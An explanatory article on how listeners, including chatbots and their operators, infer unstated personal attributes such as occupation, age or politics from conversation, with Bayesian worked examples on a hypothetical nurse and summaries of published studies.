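# How conversation reveals what a speaker has not said: inferring personal attributes message by message

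## What a listener can learn without being told

Attribute inference means working out an unstated fact about a person from what they say or write. An attribute is any fact that takes one of several values, such as occupation, age bracket or religion. The listener is whoever forms a belief about the attribute, whether a friend, a chatbot, the company that runs the chatbot, or someone who reads the log a year later. Computer scientists were working on the problem by 2005, using transcripts of telephone calls. The problem matters more now that people have long conversations about work, illness and family with assistants such as ChatGPT, which run on language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it).

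Suppose someone writes to such an assistant over an evening. They first ask for a meal that will still taste good cold at three in the morning, then which insoles hold up through twelve hours on hard floors. Later they ask how to get iodine out of a pale blue tunic, and finally how to explain a delay to a worried family without promising anything. They never mention a job. After the first message, they could be a baker, a security guard or a student with a deadline. The insoles make the student unlikely, the iodine suggests a clinic or a hospital, and by the fourth message most readers would guess that this is a nurse working nights. They might be wrong, since a veterinary nurse could send the same four messages.

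If the writer had said "I'm a nurse", that would have been disclosure, in which the speaker states or confirms the attribute. The evening chat allows only inference, in which the listener works out the attribute from clues. *Listening between the Lines* (Tigunova, Yates and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two sentences. "I work for Microsoft as a software engineer" discloses a profession, and a program that looks for the right sentence pattern can pick it out. "I write product code in Redmond" contains no job title, but anyone who knows that Microsoft has its headquarters in Redmond will draw much the same conclusion.

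Sometimes a single word is strong evidence. In another of their examples, a user asks where to have "brekky", and the system infers that the user is Australian, though British people say it too, so the clue isn't conclusive. More often the evidence comes in small pieces. Tigunova and colleagues' program learned to rank "scientist" highly for people who often use words like *theory*, *mathematical* and *species*, none of which would be enough alone. Small clues are harder to withhold. Someone who wants to hide their nationality can avoid "brekky", but it is hard to say which of the four evening messages the nurse should have left out.

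A message can also reveal personal information without containing anything that looks like an identifier. Software for redacting chat logs mostly searches for names, addresses, account numbers and similar details. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial detector of this kind on real chatbot conversations. In one, a user asked how much cannabis to put in a single glass of milk. The detector flagged nothing because the message contained no name or number, even though it revealed a drug habit.

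Researchers who want to measure inference by itself first have to remove what users disclose about themselves, and passing remarks make this tricky. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, had a language model read every message in a large set of ChatGPT histories and set aside those that declared an age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. These included messages with openings like "Being a 22-year-old student", where the user mentions the fact while asking about something else.

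### Beliefs as probabilities

A listener seldom knows the answer outright, so it helps to write a belief as a list of probabilities, one for each possible value, that add up to 1. Suppose the speaker in the evening chat can only be a nurse, warehouse worker, baker or security guard. Before the first message, a listener with no reason to favour any of these jobs gives each a probability of 0.25. This starting belief is called the prior. After the fourth message, the listener might give nurse 0.88 and each of the others 0.04. This updated belief is called the posterior. These numbers are made up, but Bayes' rule shows how to calculate the posterior from the prior and the messages. The posterior after one message becomes the prior for the next.

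Equal priors are a convenient assumption. A listener who knows that the town has one bakery and six warehouses should start with unequal priors, and so should one who met the speaker in a hospital canteen. Two listeners can read identical messages and end up with different beliefs just because their priors differ.

Entropy condenses the doubt left in a belief to a single number, which researchers measure in bits. The recipe is to multiply each probability by the base-2 logarithm of its inverse and add up the results:

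H = Σ p · log₂(1/p)

Four equally likely jobs have an entropy of 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single out one of them. The posterior above has an entropy of about 0.72 bits, and certainty has zero. Entropy measures how settled a belief is, not whether it is right. If the writer is a veterinary nurse, a job missing from the list, the listener's entropy is still about 0.72 bits even though every job on the list is wrong.

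Much of the research uses as its listener a classifier, a program that assigns a message or its author to a category. It might label the insoles question "health", for example, or its writer "25–34". Many classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1 but report only the category, chosen by whether the score is above or below 0.5. An author who scores 0.51 gets the same label as one who scores 0.99, so a reader who sees only the labels can't tell how many were close to guesses.

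### Who is listening, and to what

A human partner usually knows something about the speaker beforehand and can draw on the current conversation and any earlier ones with them. An assistant has the current conversation and, if it has persistent memory (notes on a user that it keeps and consults in later conversations), some information from earlier ones.

The company that runs an assistant can see things that no conversation partner could. OpenAI now predicts whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18; Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, reported the start of the rollout on January 20, 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists signals including how long the account has existed, the usual hours of activity, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics a person talks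 about. There, OpenAI also warns that the system may override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up and place the account in the teenage category.

Later readers of a log may have months of messages and can reread them as often as they like. Among these readers, Zaman and Garimella mention researchers, users of public datasets, courts that order companies to retain logs, and advertisers. Mireshghallah and colleagues add data brokers and anyone who breaks in. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) models this reader as someone who obtains an assistant's whole record of a user, knows nothing else about the user, and has a language model interpret the record.

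People increasingly let assistants write to hotels, colleagues and restaurants for them, and the recipients see only what the assistant writes, not the user's own messages. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, give the case of an assistant booking a hotel for a user with diabetes. The assistant asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast without mentioning the illness, but the travel coordinator can guess it from these requests. Huang and colleagues call such a recipient "honest-but-curious", meaning someone who asks no leading questions but draws conclusions from the messages they receive.

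Their study also shows how much it matters where a researcher draws the line between disclosure and inference. They count a reply as direct disclosure if it contains a word from a fixed list, which for this attribute includes "diabetes", "diabetic" and "T1D". A reply about carrying insulin on board a plane contains none of these words, so it counts as inference, though most people would say it reveals the condition just as clearly. The rule is easy to apply consistently, but it puts some very strong hints in the same class as weak ones, such as a request for an unsweetened drink.

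For any of these listeners, leakage is how much the messages improve their ability to guess an attribute correctly. It is defined as an improvement because someone who guesses "not pregnant" about every stranger will usually be right without having learned anything. Huang and colleagues account for this by having the assistant write the same reply twice, once with the sensitive records in its memory and once without them, and subtracting the recipient's success on the second from its success on the first. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* reports the share of a user's attribute values, out of 24 attributes, that its reader infers correctly from the full record. Both measures are reasonable, but their percentages are not directly comparable.

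### Why a guess can do harm

Each of the four evening messages was harmless, and the writer chose to send it, so it is fair to ask what there is to complain about. The usual answer in this field comes from the privacy theorist Helen Nissenbaum, who argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that privacy depends on whether information moves in keeping with the norms of the setting it came from. Describing a flow of information requires specifying five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared (in confidence, for instance, or for sale). When a patient shares a diagnosis with a doctor, the flow respects the norms of medicine. If the doctor passes it to the patient's employer, the flow breaks those norms, though the diagnosis is the same. On this view, privacy has little to do with secrecy,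 and a person can share a great deal without losing privacy.

Inference produces a different kind of information from what was shared. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, discusses Target, an American department store that analysed purchase records to identify pregnant customers. Shoppers accepted that the store knew what they had bought, but not that it should know they were pregnant. Nissenbaum rejects the standard defence that the company held the purchase records legitimately and that anyone may reason about what they own. She argues that nobody would defend building a fertilizer bomb on the grounds that each ingredient is benign by itself.

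She claims that the ability to derive a fact does not settle who may have it, so each new flow needs its own evaluation. She does not claim that the strict norms around pregnancy automatically extend to vitamins and toiletries, or that the loose norms around vitamins extend to pregnancy. That leaves much to evaluate, particularly where no norms exist yet. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, distinguish a breach, where a flow departs from an established norm, from a lacuna, where no norm covers it. Much of what a chatbot company could infer probably falls into a lacuna, since there are hardly any expectations about what a company may conclude from questions about insoles, unlike the old expectations about what a doctor may do with a patient's confidences.

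Huang and colleagues avoid the difficulty by counting any correct inference by the recipient as a violation in tasks that don't require the sensitive fact, because the recipient can't unlearn it. This makes measurement straightforward, but it is a stricter standard than contextual integrity, which treats even a breach as a reason to look further before condemning.

Wrong guesses cause a different harm from correct ones. Zaman and Garimella, who studied ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, divide the harm by who the user is. Users who fit the patterns the model relies on have their private attributes exposed, while others are assigned the wrong ones, such as a woman classified as a man because she asks about programming. Her gender has stayed private, in a sense, but any system that relies on the guess will treat her as a man.

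A wrong guess can also leave the user with less privacy than a correct one would have. When OpenAI's system misjudges an adult as under 18, OpenAI restricts the account as it would a teenager's. To lift the restrictions, the adult must give Persona, an outside verification company, a live selfie or a government ID, depending on the country. Either is a far more explicit disclosure than anything in the chat. The user can decline and keep the restrictions.

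Errors may also last if the listener writes them down. In a small pilot in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), language models kept notes on two invented users over eight simulated rounds of conversation. Some of the models built profiles with more than 120 inferred attributes from three initial facts. The models had instructions to keep their earlier notes, which raised the count, so the figure is a poor guide to what an ordinary assistant does. Still, three facts are unlikely to support anything like 120 reliable conclusions.

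### From telephone transcripts to language models

Garera and Yarowsky (2009), in *Modeling Latent Biographic Attributes in Conversational Genres*, tried to infer gender, age and native language from conversation transcripts and email, in English and Arabic. They built on a 2005 method for classifying telephone calls. Besides vocabulary, they measured utterance length, the speaker's share of the conversation, speaking rate and the frequency of filler words. They also accounted for the conversation partner, because people talk differently in same-gender and mixed-gender conversations.

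Blogs and social media gave researchers far more text, and Twitter became a popular source. By the early 2010s the typical model needed thousands of tweets per author, more than most people ever write. In *Inferring User Political Preferences from Streaming Communications*, Volkova, Coppersmith and Van Durme (2014) asked how few tweets would be enough. They gave each American Twitter user a prior probability of 0.5 of being a Republican and updated it with each new tweet. That prior suited their main sample of 516 Democrats and 515 Republicans, assembled around the 2012 election, but it would suit a randomly chosen stranger less well.

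Tigunova and colleagues applied neural networks to dialogue in 2019, after a few groups had tried them on tweets. Earlier systems had mostly relied on features that researchers picked by hand, whereas theirs learned which words and utterances to weigh most heavily for each attribute. It needed labelled examples for every attribute, which the team took from Reddit posts, film scripts and conversations in which paid participants played an assigned character. The film scripts had more criminals and detectives than waiters or engineers, so a program trained on them would learn from a skewed sample of occupations.

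From 2023, researchers no longer needed labelled examples. A general language model has already learned many associations between how people write and who they are, so a researcher can give it someone's messages and ask for the writer's age or job. Early work used public Reddit profiles. By May 2026, Zaman and Garimella were using the method on the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people, and in October Huang and colleagues applied it to messages the user hadn't written.

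## How a listener updates a belief with each message

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. If one speaker in 50 is a nurse, a listener who knows nothing else should give a 2% probability that the speaker is a nurse, or odds of 0.02/0.98, which is 1 to 49. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

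The rule comes from calculating a single quantity in two ways. Take the probability that a speaker is a nurse and also sends a certain message. It equals the share of nurses among speakers times the chance that a nurse sends the message. It also equals the chance that any speaker sends the message times the share of nurses among those who do. With a vertical bar for "given":

P(nurse) × P(message | nurse) = P(message) × P(nurse | message)

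The same equation holds for people who aren't nurses. Dividing one by the other removes P(message) and leaves Bayes' rule in odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(message | nurse) / P(message | not a nurse)

The fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely a nurse is to send the message than someone who is not a nurse. A ratio above 1 raises the belief, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

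P(message) drops out, which helps because nobody knows how likely a stranger is to type a particular sentence about insoles. The statistician I. J. Good makes a similar point about trials in *Weight of Evidence*. The exact evidence in a case is very improbable whether the accused is guilty or innocent, so a juror will find it easier to judge the ratio of the two probabilities than either one alone.

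Good illustrates this with two dice, one fair and one loaded to show a six a third of the time. Each six doubles the odds that the die being rolled is the loaded one, since the chance of a six is 1/3 with the loaded die and 1/6 with the fair one. Any other result multiplies those odds by 4/5, so a run without sixes is evidence that the die is fair.

### Many messages

The listener multiplies the odds by each message's likelihood ratio in turn. This is correct if the messages are independent given the attribute, meaning that once you know whether the speaker is a nurse, their earlier messages don't help you predict the next one. Messages meet this condition only roughly. Someone having a bad week may complain about night shifts three times, and counting every complaint at full weight makes the listener too confident.

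Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

final log-odds = initial log-odds + the sum of the messages' log likelihood ratios

Alan Turing scored evidence this way while breaking codes during the Second World War. In *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, Good (1979) explains that Turing named the unit a "ban" after Banbury, where the codebreakers' score sheets were printed. A deciban is a tenth of a ban, so the evidence in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Good thought that one deciban, a ratio of about 5/4, was roughly the smallest difference in evidence that a person can notice.

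### Eight messages from a possible nurse

Suppose a listener uses a classifier to label the topic of each message as shift work, health or other. The table shows how often messages from nurses and from other people get each label. The numbers are invented.

| Label | Nurses | Everyone else | Likelihood ratio | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift work | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 | +4.8 |
| Health | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.5 | +4.0 |
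| Other | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.71 | −1.5 |

Even nurses mostly write about other things, and both informative labels are far from conclusive. The listener starts from the 2% prior, and the speaker sends eight messages.

| Turn | Label | Likelihood ratio | Total in decibans | Odds | Belief in "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | −16.9 | 0.020 | 2.0% |
| 1 | Other | 0.71 | −18.4 | 0.014 | 1.4% |
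| 2 | Shift work | 3 | −13.6 | 0.043 | 4.1% |
| 3 | Health | 2.5 | −9.7 | 0.108 | 9.8% |
| 4 | Other | 0.71 | −11.2 | 0.076 | 7.1% |
| 5 | Shift work | 3 | −6.4 | 0.229 | 18.6% |
| 6 | Health | 2.5 | −2.4 | 0.572 | 36.4% |
| 7 | Shift work | 3 | +2.3 | 1.72 | 63.2% |
| 8 | Health | 2.5 | +6.3 | 4.29 | 81.1% |

You can check the first rows by counting people. Among 1,000 speakers there are 20 nurses and 980 others. On average, 12 of the nurses and 833 of the others open with a message labelled "other", so nurses make up 1.4% of those 845 speakers. About 2 of these nurses and 42 of the others follow with a message about shift work, which brings the share of nurses to 4.1%. Nurses were three times as likely to send the shift-work message, but they were so outnumbered at the start that they are still a small share of the group.

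Later messages look more revealing than earlier ones when the belief is expressed as a percentage. The health message at turn 3 adds fewer than 6 percentage points and the one at turn 6 adds almost 18, yet each provides the same 4 decibans of evidence. The earlier message adds fewer points because the belief is still low at that stage. A listener who reports only the likelier answer would say "not a nurse" for the first six turns and switch to "nurse" at the seventh.

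Shuffling the eight messages changes the intermediate probabilities but not the final 81.1%, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Good suggests using this fact when weighing evidence, by imagining that the evidence had arrived in a different order. The final probability does depend heavily on the prior. Together the eight messages multiply the odds by about 210, so a listener who met the speaker in a hospital canteen and started at 30% would end at 98.9%, while one who started at 0.1% would reach only 17%.

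The table also assumes that the speaker picks the topics. If the listener had just asked about night shifts, a reply about night shifts would be much weaker evidence.

### Getting a likelihood ratio from a classifier

The topic classifier in the example labels only the topic of a message, and the listener uses the table of label frequencies to connect that topic to a job. Many other classifiers estimate the attribute directly. They take a message and return a probability, say 0.75, that a nurse wrote it. That probability already includes a prior, the share of nurses in the training data, so it may differ from the listener's posterior.

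To recover the likelihood ratio, divide that prior out. If the classifier returns a probability q, and nurses made up a share π of its training data, then:

likelihood ratio = [q / (1 − q)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for neural networks, so that a listener can combine the ratio with whatever prior suits the people the classifier will be used on. If nurses were 20% of the training data, an output of 0.75 gives a ratio of 3 ÷ 0.25, or 12. If they were half of it, the training odds are 1, so the output odds equal the likelihood ratio, here 3. *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (2026) relies on this equality to estimate ratios that are too hard to calculate directly. For a speaker with a 2% prior, a ratio of 3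 raises the belief to 5.8%, far below the classifier's output of 75%.

If a listener doesn't remove the classifier's training prior, the error grows with every message. Suppose 2% of the speakers in the training data were nurses, matching the true rate. For a message that has no bearing on whether the speaker is a nurse, such as a remark about the weather, the classifier correctly returns 2%, or odds of 1:49. A listener who mistakes these odds for a likelihood ratio divides their current odds by 49 after each such message. After two messages, the odds have fallen from 1:49 to about 1:118,000, although neither message provided any evidence.

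Training data often has the wrong proportions for good reasons. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, mention case-control studies, in which researchers recruit people with and without a condition in numbers that don't match the population. Counting the training examples isn't always enough to find the prior, either, because developers sometimes give one class extra weight during training, and *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) points out that those weights then set the prior. Developers of speaker verification systems, which check whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker, commonly avoid the problem by training the system to output likelihood ratios, because they don't know what the prior will be in use.

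The formula assumes that the classifier's probabilities are right for its own training mix, which may not be true. One test is to collect the messages for which the calculated ratio is about 3 and check whether nurses produce such messages at three times the rate of other people. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) defines perfect calibration by this condition, that the likelihood ratio of the reported ratio equals the reported ratio.

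Good describes another check, which Turing discovered. The likelihood ratio in favour of an attribute should average exactly 1 over people who do not have it. The nurse table passes, since 0.05 × 3 + 0.10 × 2.5 + 0.85 × 0.706 = 1. If the average over known non-nurses is 1.4, the ratios are too high.

### Allowing for the classifier's mistakes

A topic classifier sometimes mislabels a message about a night out as shift work. If the listener builds the frequency table by running the classifier on messages from people whose jobs are known, the table already includes these mistakes and they need no further correction. The listener does need to correct for them if the table is based on what people really wrote about.

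If the classifier can mislabel messages, the listener adds the probabilities of a correct label and a mistaken one. Suppose 15% of nurses' messages and 5% of other people's are about shift work. The classifier recognises 80% of shift-work messages but also puts that label on 5% of messages about anything else. A nurse's message then gets the label with probability 0.80 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.1625, and anyone else's with probability 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0875. These errors reduce the likelihood ratio from 3 to 1.86. Three such labels multiply the odds that the speaker is a nurse by about 6, compared with 27 for three error-free labels.

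Almost all of the loss comes from false alarms. If the classifier missed a fifth of shift-work messages but never raised a false alarm, the label would still have a ratio of 3 but would appear less often. The calculation also uses the same error rates for everyone. If nurses use slang that the classifier doesn't recognise, the listener needs separate error rates for nurses and for other people.

### Several possible answers, and answers that change

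Occupation has far more than two possible values, so the listener keeps a score for each one. When a new message arrives, the listener multiplies each score by the probability that someone with that occupation would send it, then divides each result by the total so that the beliefs add up to 1.

Using the full list can change the conclusion a lot. In the nurse example, "everyone else" includes both security guards, who often mention shifts, and accountants, who rarely do. Suppose a tenth of that group are shift workers outside health care. The table lists them separately, with frequencies chosen so that the combined group still has 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85.

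| Group | Prior | Shift work | Health | Other | Belief after the eight messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 2.0% | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 40.7% |
| Shift workers outside health care | 9.8% | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 57.4% |
| Everyone else | 88.2% | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 1.9% |

The same eight messages now leave "nurse" at 41% instead of 81%, behind the warehouse workers and guards. The two calculations agree exactly after one message, so no single message accounts for the difference. They diverge because a non-nurse who has mentioned shift work once is probably one of the people who will mention it again, and the two-way calculation does not carry this information from one message to the next. According to Good, weights of evidence usually add up neatly only when each hypothesis is simple, and "not a nurse" combines many hypotheses.

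People also change jobs. A listener can allow for this by adding a step between messages that moves some probability from the current answer to the alternatives. Suppose 10% of nurses leave the profession each year and enough people join to keep the share of nurses at 2%. A reader who was 81.1% sure that the speaker was a nurse at the end of the log should be 73% sure a year later, and 48% sure after five years without messages. New messages then update the belief as usual. Without this step, a message from ten years ago counts as much as one from this morning, which is reasonable when inferring a person's native language but not when inferring whether they are pregnant.

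### Early tests on speech and tweets

*Streaming Analysis of Discourse Participants* (Van Durme, 2012) was among the first papers to update an estimate of a personal attribute with every message. Van Durme's program estimated a speaker's gender from transcripts of telephone conversations involving 520 people, revising the estimate after each utterance, and later did the same with nearly three million tweets. In both cases accuracy rose as more messages arrived. The strongest clues included phrases that came close to disclosing gender, such as "my wife" and "my husband", and slighter ones such as a transcribed laugh.

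His program never had to store the conversation. For each person it kept two numbers, a running total of word weights and a count of the words so far. With some approximation both fitted into 16 bits, which lowered accuracy on the tweets by perhaps one percentage point. Van Durme presents this as a possible gain for privacy, because a system can extract what it needs from a message and then discard it. The same property is less comforting in the nurse example, where the listener needs only the running total in decibans, so deleting the chat log would leave the belief intact.

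Van Durme's score is an average, however, whereas Bayes' rule calls for a sum of log-likelihood ratios. If 100 messages each have a likelihood ratio of 1.1, their average is still 1.1, which is weak evidence. Summing the logs is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, which gives about 14,000. An average becomes steadier as messages accumulate but doesn't grow more certain. It is therefore safer when the messages largely repeat each other, but it wastes evidence when they don't.

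Volkova and colleagues used the full Bayesian update in their 2014 study of American Twitter users. Writing R for Republican and D for Democrat, they calculated:

P(R | tweets) = P(R) × Π P(tweet | R) / [P(R) × Π P(tweet | R) + P(D) × Π P(tweet | D)]

Here Π means the product over all tweets so far. The formula is the odds rule written as a probability, and it includes the independence assumption, which is left for later models to relax. With P(R) at 0.5 the priors cancel, so the result depends only on the tweets. The evidence came from a classifier based on which words a tweet contained. For each user, the classifier was trained on equal amounts of Republican and Democratic text, excluding that user's own tweets.

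The researchers tested the method on three groups of Twitter users. The largest consisted of users who, shortly before the 2012 election, followed both candidates on one party's presidential ticket but not both on the other's. The second came from an earlier study that used party labels from a Twitter directory where users listed themselves. For the third, the researchers sought less politically active people, choosing users from Maryland, Virginia and Delaware who stated a political preference in their profiles.

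| Group | Users | Accuracy, all tweets at once | Accuracy, tweet by tweet | Tweet by tweet, with other people's tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of the candidates | 1,031 | 72% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Users from the directory | 371 | 89% | 89% | 99.9% |
| Users from the three states | 270 | 57% | 84% | 88% |

The last column adds tweets by people connected to the user, such as those the user follows, mentions or retweets. These tweets were good evidence of the user's politics, so a person who hardly posts may still be easy to classify.

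Roughly 100 tweets were often enough, but how long it takes to post that many depends on the person. At 75% accuracy and using only people's own tweets, the model took 3.6 hours to classify 100 of the Republicans who followed the candidates, and 2.2 hours to classify 100 of the Democrats. In the directory group, 100 Republicans took 20 weeks and 100 Democrats took 8.9 weeks. In the three states, 100 Republicans took 12 weeks and 80 Democrats took 19. Volkova and colleagues attribute the gap to posting habits, because the candidates' followers tweeted about 800 times as often as the users from the directory. Part of the gap is an artefact, because the people counted were the quickest fifth of each party in the first group but more than half of each party in the other two.

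The number of tweets needed also varied. Beliefs about the candidates' followers settled after a half to a third as many tweets as beliefs about the directory users. In the three-state group, the average belief in the right party was still only about 0.9 for Republicans and 0.86 for Democrats after 250 tweets. The paper cites an estimate that 85% of Twitter users posted less than once a day, so even 100 tweets would take most of them more than three months.

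I would not credit Bayes' rule with the whole jump from 72% to 99.5%.

The two tests also differed in how they represented words and divided users between training and testing, so the update rule may account for only part of the gain. In a follow-up, *Online Bayesian Models for Personal Analytics in Social Media*, Volkova and Van Durme (2015) kept Bayes' rule and varied the training. Besides the usual fixed training set, they tried adding to the set step by step and paying online workers to label more examples.

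### Why politically vocal users flatter the result

To measure how accurately a listener guesses people's politics, a researcher needs people whose politics are already known, and the easiest to find are those who announce them. These people also tend to write about politics more often and in more partisan language, so their messages have larger likelihood ratios than other people's. A test on them therefore overstates what a listener could learn from most people.

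Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, measured the size of this effect. They ran the same kind of classifier on American politicians, on users who declared a political side in their profiles, and on "modest" users, who sometimes mentioned politics but declared nothing. To label the modest users, five paid workers read up to ten political tweets from each person, and the researchers kept the person only if at least three workers agreed on a party. The researchers picked these tweets by hashtags that both parties used about equally, because partisan hashtags would have selected the people who were easiest to classify.

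| Group | Users | Accuracy | Always guessing the larger party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 397 | 91% | 51% |
| Declared partisans | 1,837 | 84% | 53% |
| Modest users | 262 | 68% | 60% |

The last column, calculated from the number of Republicans and Democrats in each group, makes the result starker. Calling every modest user a Democrat would have been right 60% of the time, and the classifier, with up to 1,000 tweets per person, was only 8 percentage points more accurate. For politicians the gain was 40 points.

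Modest users' words give less evidence of their party than politicians' words do. Cohen and Ruths found that the hashtag #gop was the third most common among politicians but ranked 482nd among modest users. The topics that Republicans and Democrats wrote about overlapped by 37% among politicians and by 61% among modest users. When both parties write about much the same things, most messages have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so the listener's belief hardly changes.

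Training on vocal people and then applying the classifier to quieter ones doesn't solve the problem. Classifiers trained on one of the three groups and tested on another scored between 54% and 72%. Even the score on the modest group is probably higher than the method would get on ordinary users, because the group leaves out everyone who never mentions politics and everyone on whom the workers couldn't agree. Only about 3% of the 10,000 ordinary users that Cohen and Ruths started with were included.

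The nurse table could have the same error. If a researcher built it from people with "nurse" in their profiles, it would describe those who most like to talk about the job. Suppose ordinary nurses mention shift work in 8% of their messages, rather than the 15% in the table, and write more about other things. The eight messages should then take the belief to 45%, but a listener using the original table would still report 81%.

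## How fast a belief sharpens, and when it stays vague or goes wrong

The eight messages from the possible nurse were unusually revealing. Six of them were about shift work or health, although the frequency table has nurses raising those topics only 40% of the time. To find out how quickly a listener learns from an ordinary nurse, take the log likelihood ratio of each label and average them, weighting each by how often nurses produce it:

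0.15 × ln 3 + 0.25 × ln 2.5 + 0.60 × ln 0.706 ≈ 0.185

Statisticians call this average the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of frequencies. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. One nat is about 4.3 decibans, so an average message from a nurse provides 0.8 decibans of evidence. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if nurses and other people produce every label equally often.

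Moving a belief from 2% to 95% means multiplying the odds by 49 × 19 = 931, or adding 6.84 nats. At 0.185 nats per message, that takes about 37 messages. Eight messages of average strength would bring the belief to only 8%, compared with 81% in the worked example. The standard deviation across nurses is about 22 messages, so one nurse might need 20 and another 60.

Evidence that someone isn't a nurse builds up a little more slowly than evidence that someone is. Averaged over the labels that people who aren't nurses produce, each message gives 0.150 nats against "nurse". Volkova and colleagues saw a similar imbalance on Twitter, where the average belief approached certainty faster for Democrats than for Republicans even though the training data were balanced. They suggest that the Democrats' wording expressed their politics more strongly.

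### When a listener has read enough

Someone with a long log has to decide when to stop reading. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, uses two thresholds. Let α be the share of non-nurses whom the listener is willing to call nurses by mistake, and β the share of nurses the listener is willing to miss. After each message, the listener looks at the product of the likelihood ratios so far:

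stop and answer "nurse" if the product reaches (1 − β) / α

stop and answer "not a nurse" if it falls to β / (1 − α)

The listener keeps reading until one of the thresholds is reached. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses the same rule to calculate how much text it takes to show that one language model predicts better than another.

If both error rates are 5%, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19. The test then takes about 14 messages on average for a nurse and 18 for anyone else. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with error rates this low takes fewer messages on average for either group.

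These figures are slightly too low because evidence arrives in jumps, so the message that crosses a threshold usually overshoots it. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) gives an exact formula in which the number of extra observations depends on how much this overshoot varies. The underestimate is worst when each observation carries a lot of evidence. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) applied Wald's test to debates between language models, where a single round provided nearly 2 nats of evidence. The textbook formula predicted 1.3 to 1.4 rounds, but simulated debates took 2.3 to 2.4. In the nurse example, no message adds more than ln 3, or 1.1 nats, so the true average for reaching 95% is between 37 and 43 messages.

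Wald's error rates also leave out the prior. If 20 of 1,000 speakers are nurses, the 5% test would correctly flag 19 of them and wrongly flag 49 of the other 980, so only 28% of the people it flags would be nurses. To be right 95% of the time when calling someone a nurse, a listener has to wait until the product of the likelihood ratios reaches 931.

If the frequencies are right, a listener can wait until a belief is high and still trust it, because few people who aren't nurses will reach that level by chance. The likelihood ratio averages 1 over them, so at most one in 931 will ever push the product to 931, however long they chat. That is about one of the 980. All 20 nurses will get there eventually, so about 20 of the 21 people the listener identifies as nurses will be nurses.

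If the listener instead reads a fixed number of messages and then picks the likelier answer, the chance of a mistake falls roughly exponentially with that number, at a rate called the Chernoff information. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) uses this result to work out what an eavesdropper can learn from internet traffic without breaking the encryption. For the nurse table, the rate is about 0.042 nats, so in the long run the chance of a mistake halves about every 16 messages. This rate is much smaller than the divergence of 0.185 because mistakes come from unusual speakers, such as nurses who write mostly about other things, and they take longer to classify correctly than the average speaker.

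When there are more than two possible answers, how fast a belief sharpens depends on the pair that is hardest to tell apart. A listener may rule out "baker" within a dozen messages and still be choosing between "nurse" and "paramedic" after a hundred.

### Why doubt can grow before it shrinks

In the nurse example, the listener unexpectedly becomes more uncertain for most of the conversation as clues arrive. The last column of the table shows how far the listener is from the truth if the speaker is a nurse, measured as log₂(1 / belief in "nurse").

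| Turn | Label | Belief in "nurse" | Entropy (bits) | Distance from the truth (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2.0% | 0.14 | 5.64 |
| 1 | Other | 1.4% | 0.11 | 6.14 |
| 2 | Shift work | 4.1% | 0.25 | 4.59 |
| 3 | Health | 9.8% | 0.46 | 3.36 |
| 4 | Other | 7.1% | 0.37 | 3.82 |
| 5 | Shift work | 18.6% | 0.69 | 2.43 |
| 6 | Health | 36.4% | 0.95 | 1.46 |
| 7 | Shift work | 63.2% | 0.95 | 0.66 |
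| 8 | Health | 81.1% | 0.70 | 0.30 |

At the start, the listener is almost certain that the speaker is not a nurse, so the entropy is low. For the listener to become almost certain of the opposite, the belief that the speaker is a nurse has to pass through 50%, where entropy is highest. After eight messages, the listener is still less certain than before the conversation began, though much nearer the truth. The entropy won't drop back below 0.14 bits until the belief passes 98%.

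This is consistent with the standard theorem that evidence never increases entropy on average, because that average covers all the messages the listener might receive, and most of them come from people who aren't nurses. A first message about shift work raises the entropy from 0.141 to 0.318 bits, and one about health raises it to 0.280. But 84.5% of first messages are about something else, and those lower it to 0.108. The weighted average is 0.136 bits, slightly below the starting value.

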